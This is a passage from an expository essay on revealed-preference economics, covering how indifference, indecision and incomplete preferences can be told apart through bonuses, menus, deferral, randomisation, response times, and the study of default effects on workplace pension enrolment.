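where 1 is the just-noticeable difference, the gap in utility that she needs before she can tell which option is better. Suppose the total of the two goods gives her utility, and she has to choose between (3, 1) and (2, 2.5). The second bundle is better by 0.5, but she can't tell, so she takes (3, 1) out of habit. Adding 0.01 to the second bundle leaves the difference too small to notice, and she takes (3, 1) again. An observer using Savage's test would conclude that she strictly prefers the bundle that is in fact worse for her. Danan's theorem doesn't cover her, because nonsatiation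 requires that some tiny change would always be a strict improvement.

Dziewulski (2016), in *Eliciting the Just-Noticeable Difference*, extends Afriat's theorem to shoppers like this. He assumes that a shopper will notice if every item in a bundle grows by a large enough factor, and looks for the smallest factor that would make her purchases consistent. In supermarket scanner data for 494 households, 396 made food purchases that violated GARP. For those 396, the median factor was about 1.07, meaning that a bundle would have to be about 7% bigger for the household to notice. This estimate attributes every inconsistency to unnoticed differences, though some could come from changes in taste or from different members of the household doing the shopping. But if the true threshold is anywhere near 7%, an economist could learn nothing from offering a one-cent bonus on a week's groceries.

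### Can action ever show indifference?

Some economists of the Austrian school deny that there is a problem to solve. Murray Rothbard wrote that "indifference can never be demonstrated by action". He held that every choice shows a definite preference, and that someone who was indifferent between two options could not choose between them.

The philosopher Robert Nozick replied that Austrian economics needs the concept of indifference. The law of diminishing marginal utility applies to successive units of a commodity, such as pounds of butter, and these count as units of the same commodity only because people are indifferent between them. Walter Block answered that a seller with a hundred pounds of butter regards them as interchangeable until he decides to sell one, which then becomes a different good that he values less than the others. *Choice and Indifference* (2010), a reply to Rothbard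 and his followers in a journal of Austrian economics, objects that this reverses cause and effect, since preferences are supposed to explain choices, and that nothing about the butter has changed.

Hans-Hermann Hoppe proposed a different defence. A mother sees her sons Peter and Paul drowning and can save only one. If she loves them equally and saves Peter, Hoppe says, her action shows only that she prefers saving one child to saving none, and the correct description of her choice leaves out which son she saved. This seems right for someone who happens to start a walk to the park with her left foot, but it is harder to believe of the mother, who surely knows which son she is swimming towards. *Choice and Indifference* adds that, on Hoppe's account, two people in the same situation may have different numbers of options, because the number depends on what they are indifferent between.

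*Choice and Indifference* proposes instead that a choice shows only that the chosen option is no worse than the others. The mother saves one of her sons because she prefers either rescue to letting both drown. Her indifference doesn't explain why she saves Peter rather than his brother, and economics need not explain it. A prisoner chained to a wall can only sit still or rock from side to side, so he will do one or the other even if he doesn't care which.

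Rothbard is right that a single choice cannot reveal indifference, and his critic agrees. Savage's test uses several choices, made with and without a bonus. A follower of Rothbard could still interpret each one as a strict preference. The agent would strictly prefer (3, 1) to (2, 2), and also strictly prefer every slightly improved version of (2, 2) to (3, 1). This is the discontinuous ranking from Danan's example, and no choice can refute it. Anyone who accepts it must believe that a strict preference can be too weak to outweigh any improvement, however small.

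### Letting people accept several options

An experimenter could also ask people whether they are indifferent. In the listening tests in *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement* (2026), people compare two versions of a recording and can answer "no preference", as one would expect them to when they can't tell the versions apart. Researchers still debate whether to offer this answer, and an international standard for paired comparisons leaves it out. Someone who is indifferent loses nothing by giving this answer, but also loses nothing by naming a recording at random.

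Bouacida ran an experiment in a Paris laboratory that gave people a reason to report their ties. Participants chose among four paid tasks: adding numbers, correcting spelling, memorising letters and copying letters. They faced all 11 menus of two or more tasks and could accept as many tasks from each menu as they liked. At the end, the computer drew one menu, then one of the tasks they had accepted from it, and they did that task for three minutes.

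Participants went through the menus twice, once with no bonus and once with a bonus of up to one cent, proportional to the share of the menu they accepted. With two tasks on the menu, accepting one paid half a cent and accepting both paid a full cent. Someone who values one task at over a cent more than the other should accept only that task, because accepting both gives her an even chance of getting the worse one. Someone who is indifferent should accept both to earn the extra half cent.

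Without a bonus, people may leave out some of the options they consider best, since including them gains them nothing. With a bonus, they may include some that are slightly worse. If $c(S)$ is the true set of best options on menu $S$, then in theory

$$c_0(S) \subseteq c(S) \subseteq c_1(S),$$

where $c_0$ and $c_1$ are the sets they accept without and with the one-cent bonus. When the two observed sets are the same on every menu, the true set is fully identified. This was so for 18% of the 180 participants in the main analysis. For another 40%, the sets were nested as the theory requires but not always equal. The remaining 42% accepted at least one task without the bonus that they turned down with it, usually on only a couple of menus.

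Fifty-one people, including 17 of the 180, had to choose exactly one task from each menu. The table compares how often people's choices satisfied the weak axiom and, for those whose choices did, how many of the six possible pairs of tasks were ties.

| Method | People | Satisfied the weak axiom | Average ties, out of 6 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to name one task | 51 | 57% | 0, by assumption |
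| Any number, no bonus | 180 | 44% | 1.65 |
| Any number, one-cent bonus | 180 | 40% | 2.89 |
| Fully identified | 33 | 97% | 2.12 |
| Partly identified | 72 | 92% (possible) | 2.08 |

People accepted more than one task in 54% of choices, and only 15% of participants always accepted a single task when there was no bonus. Ties therefore seem to be common, even for tasks Bouacida expected people to feel strongly about, but it is harder to say how common. The 97% comes from people who gave the same answers twice, so they were likely to be consistent in other ways too. The 92% includes anyone for whom some consistent ranking fits between the two sets of answers. Bouacida also removed nine people who accepted everything every time, on the grounds that the experiment had no effect on them, though they are the people most likely to have been indifferent to everything.

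Some ties probably reflect participants not knowing the tasks well. All participants read a brief description of the tasks. Some also watched a video, and others also practised each task for a minute. Bouacida estimates that the one-cent bonus added about 1.8 ties per person among those who had only the description, and that practice reduced this increase by about 1.3 ties. Some people who accepted two unfamiliar tasks may therefore have been undecided rather than indifferent.

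The experiment gives little evidence that a fixed just-noticeable difference explains people's inconsistencies. With the one-cent bonus, adding this threshold to the standard model raised the share of participants it could account for only from 40% to 42%. A model in which the threshold varies with the menu and the pair of tasks accounted for 96%, but it is also much more flexible.

### What response times add

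People tend to choose more slowly when two options are close in value. They also choose less consistently, so someone offered the same two options repeatedly will take each of them some of the time. In 1951, Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee used this inconsistency to estimate utilities from gambles. They treated a person who accepted a bet about half the time as indifferent between accepting and refusing it.

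How often someone takes an option can be misleading, though. Suppose a person's feelings about tea and coffee fluctuate. On 60% of days tea is better for her by 1 unit, and on the other 40% coffee is better by 2. She takes tea more often, but on average she gets more from coffee, since

$$0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 2 = -0.2.$$

An observer who assumed that her feelings fluctuate symmetrically would get her preference wrong. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018; journal version 2021) shows that response times can prevent this mistake. If bigger differences produce faster choices, she will be quick on the days she takes coffee and slow on the days she takes tea. If she were slower to choose coffee, the observer could rule out this explanation.

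Their criterion makes this exact. Let $p$ be the probability that she takes $x$ over $y$, and let $F_x(t)$ and $F_y(t)$ be the shares of her $x$ choices and $y$ choices that she makes within time $t$. If

$$F_y(t) \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,F_x(t) \quad \text{for all } t,$$

then the average utility of $x$ is at least as high as that of $y$, whatever the shape of the fluctuations. When $p$ is one half, her $y$ choices must be slower across the whole distribution. When $p$ is three quarters, the factor is 3, and the criterion requires only that her $y$ choices not be much faster.

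The criterion can also show that two options are equally good, because if it holds in both directions, each must be at least as good as the other. This happens only when she chooses each option half the time and is equally fast with both. An even split alone does not establish a tie, since it could also come from lopsided fluctuations like the ones for tea and coffee.

Response times can reveal which of two options an agent prefers, even if she never chose between them, provided the observer assumes symmetric fluctuations. Suppose she takes cake over an apple 80% of the time and cake over a pear 60% of the time. Comparing average response times could give the wrong answer. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that the right comparison uses a different percentile for each pair, given by $(1-p)/p$, where $p$ is the share of choices that go to cake. The observer should compare the time by which she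 has made a quarter of her cake-over-apple choices with the time by which she has made two thirds of her cake-over-pear choices. If the time for the pear is longer, the pear is closer to cake in value, and she prefers it to the apple.

*ResponseRank* (2025) applies the same regularity to machine learning. It trains a reward model, which learns a reward function from people's comparisons, using response times to gauge how strongly people prefer one option to another. It needs less data than the criterion above because it doesn't estimate full distributions of response times, but it lacks the criterion's guarantee.

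Response times can reveal indifference only if the person works out her preference afresh each time. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues suggest that choices near indifference are slow because it takes longer to discover that two options are equal than to recognise a clear favourite. Someone who found two brands of butter equally good years ago, and has bought the same one ever since, will choose it quickly and every time. Her choices and response times will both look like those of someone with a strong preference, so the observer will again have to offer her a cent to switch to find out whether she is indifferent.

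## Indifference and inability to rank

Savage's test works only if the agent can compare the options, and Danan's theorem assumes that they can. But people choosing between two very different options often can't say which they prefer, and wouldn't call them equal either. Adding a small bonus to one option would settle the choice for someone who is indifferent, but it can leave these people still unable to say which they prefer.

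### The small-improvement argument

A student can become a lawyer or a clarinettist and, after much thought, prefers neither career to the other. The law firm then raises its offer by £500 a year. She prefers this better-paid job, law⁺, to the original one, but she may still not prefer it to the clarinet, since it would be a little strange for £500 a year to decide her career.

If she had been indifferent between law and the clarinet, the £500 should have decided it, by transitivity:

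$$\text{law}^+ \succ \text{law} \sim \text{clarinet} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{law}^+ \succ \text{clarinet}.$$

If she had been indifferent between the two careers, she would have preferred a slightly improved version of one to the other. She didn't, so she wasn't indifferent. She also didn't strictly prefer either career, so she must have had no ranking of them. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument.

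A critic could reply that she does rank the careers but notices only differences above a certain size, like the coffee drinker with a thousand cups. If her just-noticeable difference is 1, then utilities of 0 for law, 0.75 for the clarinet and 1.5 for law⁺ would account for everything so far. A second raise can test this. Suppose she clearly prefers law⁺⁺ to law⁺ but still can't choose between law⁺⁺ and the clarinet. Each raise must be worth more than 1 for her to notice it, so law⁺⁺ is more than 2 above law. The critic's explanation requires the clarinet to be within 1 of both law and law⁺⁺, which is impossible.

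Another reply is that she has a ranking but doesn't know it yet. This is harder to rule out, but she can't use the ranking to choose until she knows it, so an observer would see the same behaviour as if she had none.

We can model her as rating each career for income and for music, but being unsure how much each should count. Say law scores 6 for income and 2 for music, and the clarinet scores 2 and 6. She thinks income should get a weight somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7, with the rest going to music, and she prefers one career only if it has the higher value at every weight in that range. At 0.3, law is worth 3.2 and the clarinet 4.8. At 0.7, the two values swap. Raising law's income score to 6.1 adds at most 0.07 to its value, so she remains undecided. The score would have to rise from 6 by more than 5.3 points before she preferred law at every weight.

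Her preferences therefore correspond to a set of utility functions, one for each weight, and each career has a range of values. In *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, Burone and Decancq (2026) argue that this matters for social policy, because anyone who wants a complete ranking of people by well-being has to decide how to compare overlapping ranges, and that decision is unavoidably normative.

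### A bonus that changes nothing

Suppose the student has to reply by Friday and chooses law because that form is on top of the pile. If an observer adds a small bonus to the clarinet and she chooses law again, Savage's test implies that she strictly prefers law. If the clarinet form had been on top, the same test would have implied that she strictly prefers the clarinet. In the model above, the clarinet's income score would have to rise by about 2.3 before she preferred it at every weight. An observer who kept raising the bonus until she switched might mistake this figure for the strength of her preference for law, though she has no such preference.

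An observer could also add the bonus to each option in turn. If she takes the clarinet on Monday despite a bonus on law, and law on Tuesday despite a bonus on the clarinet, neither a stable strict preference nor indifference can explain both choices. But this pattern will never appear if she always takes the top form and the law form is always on top.

### Trades that leave an undecided agent worse off

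Mandler (2009), in *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade*, argues that we can tell indifference from indecision by observing a sequence of trades, but not from a single choice. If the student chooses once between law and the clarinet, she can reasonably take either, whether she is indifferent or undecided, and the difference appears when she can swap what she has.

Suppose the student holds an offer of law⁺, and someone proposes to exchange it for a place in an orchestra. She doesn't prefer law⁺ to the orchestra place, so she has no reason to refuse, and she swaps. Then she is offered the original law job in exchange for the orchestra place. Again she has no reason to refuse, and she swaps. She will now earn £500 a year less than she would have with law⁺, though she never accepted anything she considered worse than what she gave up. Unlike the stamp collector, who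 paid for swaps she wanted, the student loses by agreeing to swaps she merely had no reason to refuse.

This can't happen to someone who swaps only between options she ranks as equal, because transitivity makes the last option as good as the first. If the student had been indifferent between law and the clarinet, she would have preferred law⁺ to the clarinet and refused the first swap.

Mandler defines indifference and indecision using only strict preferences. On one such definition, an agent is indifferent between two options if any third option that is strictly better than one is also strictly better than the other, and likewise for strictly worse. Law and the clarinet fail this condition, because law⁺ is better than law but not better than the clarinet. Neighbouring cups of coffee also fail it, because some third cup will be noticeably better or worse than one but not than the other. It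 seems right not to count the drinker as indifferent between neighbouring cups, because swapping cup by cup would leave the drinker worse off.

An observer learns less from the trades if the student sees that a series of swaps could leave her worse off. She can remember that she gave up law⁺ and refuse to exchange the orchestra place for anything worse than law⁺. Or she can refuse every swap between options she can't rank. She then never loses anything, but the observer may think she prefers whatever she happened to start with, as with people who keep a default.

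### Choices across menus

Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that an observer can separate the two conditions from choices alone. They assume that the observer sees every option the agent would accept from each menu, and they relax the weak axiom. Let $c(A)$ be the set of options she accepts from menu $A$. The textbook axiom requires her to accept $y$ from $A$ if, for *some* option $x$ in $c(A)$, she accepts $y$ from another menu that contains $x$. Eliaz and Ok require this only if it is true for *every* such $x$:

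$$\text{if } y \in A \text{ and for every } x \in c(A) \text{ there is a menu } B \text{ with } x \in B \text{ and } y \in c(B), \text{ then } y \in c(A).$$

They call this the weak axiom of revealed non-inferiority. An agent who satisfies it, along with some standard conditions, accepts every option that nothing else on the menu strictly beats. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2026) compares this model, undominated choice, with dominant choice. In dominant choice, an undecided agent accepts an option only if she considers it at least as good as everything else on the menu, and otherwise puts off choosing. The table shows what the student would accept in each case.

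| Menu | Indifferent between law and clarinet | Undecided, undominated choice | Undecided, dominant choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| law, clarinet | both | both | neither |
| law⁺, law | law⁺ | law⁺ | law⁺ |
| law⁺, clarinet | law⁺ | both | neither |
| law⁺, law, clarinet | law⁺ | law⁺ and clarinet | none |

In the undominated column, she accepts both law and the clarinet when they are the only options. When law⁺ is added, she rejects law but still accepts the clarinet. If she had been indifferent, she would have rejected both. Her choices break the textbook axiom, which requires her to accept law from the larger menu because she accepts the clarinet there and accepted law when the clarinet was also available. They satisfy the weaker axiom, because she never accepts law when law⁺ is available.

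The inference works in only one direction. If an agent always accepts or rejects two law firms' offers together, she may be indifferent between them, or she may be unable to rank them but compare each with every other option in the same way. Gerasimou points out that, under undominated choice, an agent would accept the same options if all her indifference were replaced with inability to rank. Eliaz and Ok exclude the second possibility by also assuming that, for any two options she can't rank, there is a third that she strictly ranks against one but can't rank against the other.

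This removes most of the conflict with Mandler. With a full list of what the student would accept, an observer can tell from menus that she is undecided about law and the clarinet, but not that she is indifferent between the two firms. Mandler instead starts from her strict preferences and asks which series of trades are safe for her, so an observer would need to know those preferences and see what she holds at each step. In dominant choice, menus can reveal both indifference and inability to rank, because the student accepts both of two equal options and neither of two that she can't rank. But the observer must also know whether she would put off choosing.

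### Letting people put off the choice

The economist Thomas Schelling once went to a bookshop to buy an encyclopedia. He found two attractive ones and bought neither, though he would happily have bought either if it had been the only one there. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) retell this story in *Choice, deferral, and consistency* and ask whether people choose more consistently when they can decline to choose.

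In two experiments at the University of St Andrews, participants saw all 26 menus of two or more headsets from a set of five. Some had to name one headset each time, while others could answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, the computer drew one menu for each person, who had to make a final choice from it. One person in four won the headset they chose. In the first experiment, winners who had put off the choice lost £1 from their payment, and winners who changed their minds lost £4. In the second, the costs were 50p and £6.

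People who could defer were generally more consistent when they did choose. For most people who deferred at least once, dominant choice explained their behaviour better than a complete ranking did. People who deferred also scored higher on an indecisiveness questionnaire than people who never did.

Costa-Gomes and colleagues accept that deferral alone cannot identify incomplete preferences. In the first experiment, people could try on the headphones before their final choice, so they might have deferred to learn more about them. The second experiment removed this opportunity, but someone with a complete ranking might still defer if she expected her tastes to change. Deferring cost 50p and switching later cost £6, so deferring was cheaper on average for someone who thought there was more than a one in twelve chance that she would later change her mind and pay to switch.

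These participants could name only one headset, so the experiments couldn't distinguish indifference from indecision. Gerasimou let people accept several options. The 282 participants, also at St Andrews, saw 50 menus, each offering two, three or four of six pairs of £10 gift cards for shops, cafés and restaurants. Half had to accept at least one pair from each menu, and the other half could defer. Everyone received a pair from one randomly drawn menu and up to £2.40 in cash. Deferring on that menu reduced the cash to £2.10, and switching to a pair they had earlier rejected reduced it to £1.20. Anyone who had accepted the whole menu got a random pair from it.

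An indifferent person has no reason to give up 30p to defer, since she can accept everything she considers best. Just over half of those who could defer did so at least once. They deferred on 12% of two-pair menus, 7% of three-pair menus and 4% of four-pair menus. One would expect this from people who have a clear favourite but can't rank the rest, because a larger menu is more likely to contain the favourite. The design may also have contributed, because someone who wanted to keep her options open could do so for free on a larger menu by accepting all but one of the pairs and choosing later, but on a two-pair menu she had to defer.

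Gerasimou excluded nine people who always deferred or always accepted everything, then looked for the model and ranking that best fitted each remaining person's answers. The mistake score for each answer was proportional to the difference between the accepted set and the predicted one, so accepting only *a* when the model predicted *a* and *b* counted as half a mistake. A model counted as explaining someone well if their answers to the 50 menus added up to no more than five mistakes. None of the 10,000 simulated people who answered at random in each treatment had fewer than about 14 mistakes.

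| Best-fitting model | Had to choose (138 people) | Could defer (135 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete ranking | 61 | 30 |
| Undominated choice | 16 | 7 |
| Dominant choice | 0 | 37 |
| None within five mistakes | 61 | 61 |

Overall, a complete ranking best explained the choices of 33% of people, and an incomplete one those of 22%. Of the 37 people in the dominant choice row, 30 had rankings in which they were indifferent about some pairs and undecided about others. Of the 23 in the undominated choice row, 16 had rankings that allow the distinction Eliaz and Ok draw.

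The classification is less reliable for individuals than it appears from these totals. When Gerasimou fitted the models separately to the first and second halves of the experiment, only 15 of the 74 people who could defer and whose choices were well explained had the same best model in both halves and overall. Another 17 moved from an incomplete ranking to a complete one, possibly because they worked out their preferences during the experiment.

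People who couldn't defer also accepted the whole menu more often (8.5% of the time, compared with 6.9% for people who could). Some of them may have been undecided and accepted everything instead of deferring. If so, accepting two options isn't a reliable sign of indifference, which is also a problem for Bouacida's count of ties.

### Letting people leave it to chance

Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, object that the results of experiments with deferral could have many other explanations, such as unstable tastes or a wish to keep options open. They instead collected all of a person's answers to a problem at the same time and let her randomise.

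In an online experiment, 218 students at the University of Toronto could bet on which shape was larger in each of 12 pairs, for a prize of 30 Canadian dollars. For each of the two bets on a pair, they said what chance of winning the prize in a lottery would be as good as the bet. They could also give a range of chances, and for any chance within it the computer would toss a coin to choose between the bet and the lottery. Finally, they chose one of the two bets or mixed them in any proportion.

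People might mix the two bets for three reasons. Someone who thinks each shape is equally likely to be larger is indifferent, so mixing is as good to her as either bet. Someone who distrusts her own judgement may strictly prefer to hedge, because an even mix has a 50% chance of winning whichever shape is larger. She has a complete ranking, with the mixture above either bet. And someone who can't rank the bets may mix because she has to choose something.

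Halevy and colleagues separate the second reason from the third by working out which answers a person with a complete ranking could give, even if she likes hedging. Suppose she gives a range of 45% to 55% for both bets. At 55%, she tosses a coin between the left bet and the lottery when she could have had the lottery for certain. If her ranking is complete, she must consider the coin toss at least as good as the lottery, and the same goes for the right bet. If she likes mixtures, an even mix of these two coin tosses must also be at least as good as the lottery. But this mix consists half of the lottery and half of an even mix of the two bets, so its chance of winning is

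$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.55) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.50) = 0.525.$$

An indifferent person who gave these answers would have to consider a 52.5% chance of the prize at least as good as a 55% chance, which is absurd. An undecided person can give the same answers without absurdity, because she can toss the coin without considering it at least as good as the lottery.

People mixed the two bets in 63% of rounds. Halevy and colleagues attribute 32% of these rounds to indifference, 38% to hedging and the remaining 30%, which fitted neither explanation, to incomplete preferences. This last share is in one sense a minimum, since an undecided person's answers may happen to fit a complete ranking. But it also depends on the assumptions used to rule out the other two explanations, namely that people prefer a higher chance of winning, satisfy a weak form of transitivity and treat each question separately. Confusion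 doesn't seem to explain much of this share, which was still 26% among people who answered three easy rounds correctly, excluding those rounds.

Two of the pairs show the difference between indifference and indecision most clearly. One was a pair of squares and the other a pair of rectangles, with almost the same areas. People were about equally good at picking the larger shape, betting correctly 58% of the time for squares and 55% for rectangles. But they valued both bets at exactly 50% in half of the rounds with squares and only 18% of those with rectangles. They gave a range for at least one bet in 32% of rounds with squares and 54% with rectangles. People can compare squares by a single side, but rectangles can differ in both height and width, much as the student's careers differ in both income and music. The analogy isn't perfect, because everyone in this experiment wanted the money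 and was unsure only about the facts.

In *Consciously stochastic in preference reversals*, Shi, Qiu and colleagues (2024) charged people a fee to avoid a random pick. Participants in China compared a gamble, either a 70% chance of 24 yuan or a 25% chance of 80 yuan, with a series of sure amounts. Each time, a participant could pay 0.10 yuan to take the option she wanted, or let the computer pick one at random for free. The fee addresses Danan's worry that an indifferent person might just as well toss a coin in her head, because acting on that toss would now cost her money.

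Suppose someone values the gamble at exactly 10 yuan. A random pick gives her the better option half the time, so paying to choose is worthwhile only if the better option is worth at least 0.20 yuan more than the other. She should leave the choice to the computer only for sure amounts between about 9.80 and 10.20 yuan. A much wider range suggests that she has no exact value for the gamble, or that she likes to hedge.

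Most participants knowingly left some choices to chance. Shi and colleagues consider incomplete preferences, imprecise preferences and hedging as possible explanations. They also had participants choose directly between the two gambles nine times, and used these choices to estimate how random each person's behaviour was. The estimates didn't match those based on the free random picks, so how undecided a person appears depends partly on how the experimenter asks.

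## Doing nothing and accepting defaults

A person chooses passively when she could act but doesn't. For example, if a new employee leaves her pension form in a drawer, whether she ends up saving depends on the default her employer has set. People in experiments usually can't be passive in this way, because they have to give some answer, even if it is only that they aren't choosing yet.

Suppose the default is worth $u(d)$ to her and the alternative $u(a)$, and she thinks that switching would cost her $c$ in time and effort, measured in the same units. She stays with the default when

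$$u(a) - u(d) \le c.$$

If she switches, the alternative must be better for her by at least $c$. If she stays, it may be better by up to $c$, equally good, or worse by any amount. An observer who sees her stay unenrolled, and knows that she puts the cost of the paperwork at £20, can conclude that enrolling is worth at most £20 more to her than not enrolling. Without knowing the cost, the observer can't put any limit on the gain, because a high enough cost would explain her staying however large it was.

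Economists sometimes estimate the cost by modelling the whole decision. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) describes a model by the economist Taha Choukhmane in which joining a workplace savings plan, leaving it or changing one's contribution costs 250 dollars. New employees in the model often change jobs, and they keep all of the employer's contribution only if they stay for two years. These assumptions, together with rules that lock the savings away, are enough to explain why employees are slow to join when they have to opt in and why they don't leave when the firm enrols them automatically. But nobody observed the 250 dollars directly, so a bound based on it is only as accurate as the model.

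### Procrastination, inattention and advice

Even when the cost is known, it gives the wrong bound on the benefit if the employee procrastinates. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, give the example of someone who gives all later costs and benefits half the weight of today's. She can make an investment that costs her 4 on the day she makes it and benefits her by 6 the day after. In advance, she values it at ½ × (6 − 4) = 1 and plans to make it. On the day, she values it at −4 + ½ × 6 = −1 and doesn't. An observer who knew the cost was 4 would wrongly infer that the benefit was at most 4.

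A larger benefit might not get her to act either. If the benefit is $B$, acting today is worth $-4 + \tfrac{1}{2}B$ to her, and acting tomorrow is worth $\tfrac{1}{2}(B - 4)$. Acting tomorrow looks better by 2, however large $B$ is. If she loses nothing by waiting a day and always believes she will act the next day, she will never act. She would act only if she lost at least 4 by waiting a single day. Her inaction therefore puts an upper limit on what she loses by waiting one more day, but not on what she loses by never acting.

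Some employees do seem to plan to save more and then not follow through. At one company that Beshears and colleagues discuss, two thirds of the employees who answered a survey said they were saving too little. A third of that group planned to save more within two months, but almost none did.

An inattentive employee may never have compared the options. Complicated forms have a similar effect, because working out which option is best takes effort. Two firms kept all the existing options in their savings plans but offered employees who hadn't joined a single ready-made contribution rate and mix of investments. Participation rose by 10 to 22 percentage points. These employees' earlier inaction therefore didn't show that they didn't want to save, though some of them may have taken the ready-made option as a recommendation.

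Employees can take a default as a recommendation too. Someone who thinks her employer chose the default carefully may stay with it because she expects it to be better for her, and her staying is then evidence of how much she trusts her employer. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, doubt that this explains much at the firm they studied. If employees had treated the default contribution rate as advice, those the firm had not enrolled automatically should also have moved towards that rate, and they didn't.

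### How strong default effects are and how long they last

Beshears and colleagues report enrollment at four companies that changed the default for their savings plans. When employees had to opt in, 25% to 43% had enrolled six months after joining the company. When the company enrolled them unless they opted out, 86% to 96% were enrolled by then. If enrollment reflected what employees preferred, then most preferred not to save under the first policy and most preferred to save under the second.

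Defaults have a much smaller effect on saving over a longer period. Choi and colleagues studied nine firms that introduced automatic policies between 2005 and 2011, comparing about 62,000 employees hired in the year after the change with about 56,000 hired in the year before. Automatic enrolment raised saving by an average of 0.6% of income. Some firms also raised each employee's contribution by 1% of income a year unless she opted out, which added another 0.2%. A projection from employees' first year alone, of the kind earlier studies suggested, would have put the average effect of the nine policies at 2.6% of income instead of 0.6%.

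Part of the difference arises because people change jobs, lose employer contributions by leaving early, and cash out their savings. This has little to do with whether their original inaction reflected a preference. But many employees who had to opt in also did so eventually, or raised their contributions, and caught up with much of what automatically enrolled employees were saving. In a sample of 46 plans, Choukhmane found that among employees who stayed with their firm, automatic enrolment stopped adding to total contributions after the first year.

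These employees may have wanted to save all along and procrastinated. Or they may have had a good reason to wait, because the longer an employee stays, the more likely she is to keep her employer's contribution. The inequality allows for both explanations, since an employee who stays put and later switches may do so because the perceived cost fell or because the gain rose.

A default can also lead some people to save less. Among the firms that introduced only automatic enrolment, the highest default contribution rate was 5% of income. At that firm, the new policy at first raised total contributions by 2.3% of income. Within a year the difference had shrunk to 0.6%, although many more people were still enrolled than under the old policy. Choi and colleagues think some employees who would otherwise have chosen to save more stayed at the 5% default.

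Employees rejected the annual contribution increases more often than earlier research had suggested. One well-known study found that 85% accepted them, but that figure was based mostly on who had opted out before the first increase was due. In 21 plans, Choi and colleagues found that only 43% accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. Acceptance was about 60% in a larger set of plans run by the investment company Vanguard. Those employees may have been less aware of when their contributions would rise, in which case the higher figure partly reflects inattention.

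### What two defaults reveal together

Suppose 40% of a firm's employees enrol when they have to opt in, and 90% when they have to opt out. Suppose also that nobody acts against both defaults, by enrolling only when she has to opt in. The employees then fall into three groups.

| What the employee would do | Share of employees |
|---|---|
| Enrol under either default | 40% |
| Stay out under either default | 10% |
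| Follow the default | 50% |

The firm can know these shares even if each employee only ever faces one default. Anyone who enrols when she has to opt in would also have enrolled automatically, so 40% always enrol. By the same reasoning, the 10% who opt out of automatic enrolment would never have opted in. If people in these two groups prefer what they choose, the share of all employees who prefer to enrol is at least 40% and at most 90%. Among people whom the default doesn't affect, it is

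$$\frac{0.4}{0.4 + 0.1} = 80\%.$$

Goldin and Reck set out the assumptions behind this calculation. The default must not change what people want, and which default an employee faces must be unrelated to what she would choose. Anyone who would choose the same thing under both defaults must prefer it. Finally, there must be nobody who would reject whichever default she faced. Without this last assumption, up to 10% of employees might be people who would reject either default, and the share who prefer to enrol could be anywhere from 30% to 100%.

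Goldin and Reck also assume that everyone strictly prefers one option. An employee who was indifferent or couldn't rank the options would stay with either default if switching took any effort, so she would be among the 50% who follow the default. The share who prefer to enrol would still be between 40% and 90%, but the remaining employees would no longer all prefer not to enrol.

To narrow the bounds, an economist has to make an assumption about why people follow defaults. They may have less at stake. The basic inequality implies that someone who would accept either default has a gain from enrolling between $-c$ and $c$. Suppose that $c$ is the same for everyone and that gains follow a normal distribution. Since 40% of employees gain more than $c$ and 10% lose more than $c$, the average gain must be about 0.51 standard deviations above zero, so about 70% of employees prefer to enrol. That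 share is about 59% among those who follow the default and 80% among everyone else.

Another approach is to assume that people who follow the default have the same preferences as other people of the same age, sex, race and pay. Goldin and Reck tried both approaches on data from a large American health care and insurance company that switched to automatic enrolment in April 1998. Enrolment rose from 49.1% to 85.9% after the switch, so the default made no difference to about 63% of employees, 77.7% of whom preferred to enrol.

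| Assumption about employees who follow the default | Share of them who prefer to enrol | Share of all employees |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 49–86% |
| Same preferences as everyone else | 78% | 78% |
| Same preferences as similar employees | 71% | 75% |
| Less at stake | 56% | 69% |

The estimate in the second row is probably too high, because groups in which more people ignored the default also contained more people who wanted to enrol. The last two rows give similar totals, but their estimates for employees who follow the default differ by 15 percentage points. This is a problem for a firm choosing a default, because the choice affects only those employees' enrolment.

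Goldin and Reck suggest that an experiment could provide more direct evidence. Suppose the firm in the first example gives a much simpler form to some employees, chosen at random, and 55% of them enrol when they have to opt in and 75% when they have to opt out. Then 55% always enrol and 25% never do. Each group is 15 percentage points larger than with the old form, so half of the people who stopped following the default prefer to enrol. The bounds for all employees narrow to between 55% and 75%, which excludes the 80% found among those who ignored the default with the old form. This method works only if the simpler form makes it easier to act without changing what people want.

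Experiments on defaults cannot reveal a mistake that people make under both defaults. If an employee always gives too much weight to spending now, and so would turn down the savings plan whatever the default, she counts as preferring not to save.

### Making everyone decide

A firm can also require employees to choose, a design that Beshears and colleagues call active decision. One firm told new employees that they had to say within 30 days whether they wanted to join the savings plan. About 95% did so, some after repeated reminders. The firm didn't enrol the other 5%, so there was still a default, but employees didn't know about it when they decided. The enrolment rate was between the rates under opt-in and automatic enrolment, and slightly closer to the latter.

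If everyone has to fill in the form, the effort of doing so no longer gives anyone a reason to choose one option over the other. Requiring an active decision therefore removes the main reason to doubt that an employee who stays out of the plan wants to stay out. But it also forces an answer from employees who are indifferent, can't rank the options or don't understand the plan. Their answers look like strict preferences, as Ben's did when the planner asked him about the bus stop.

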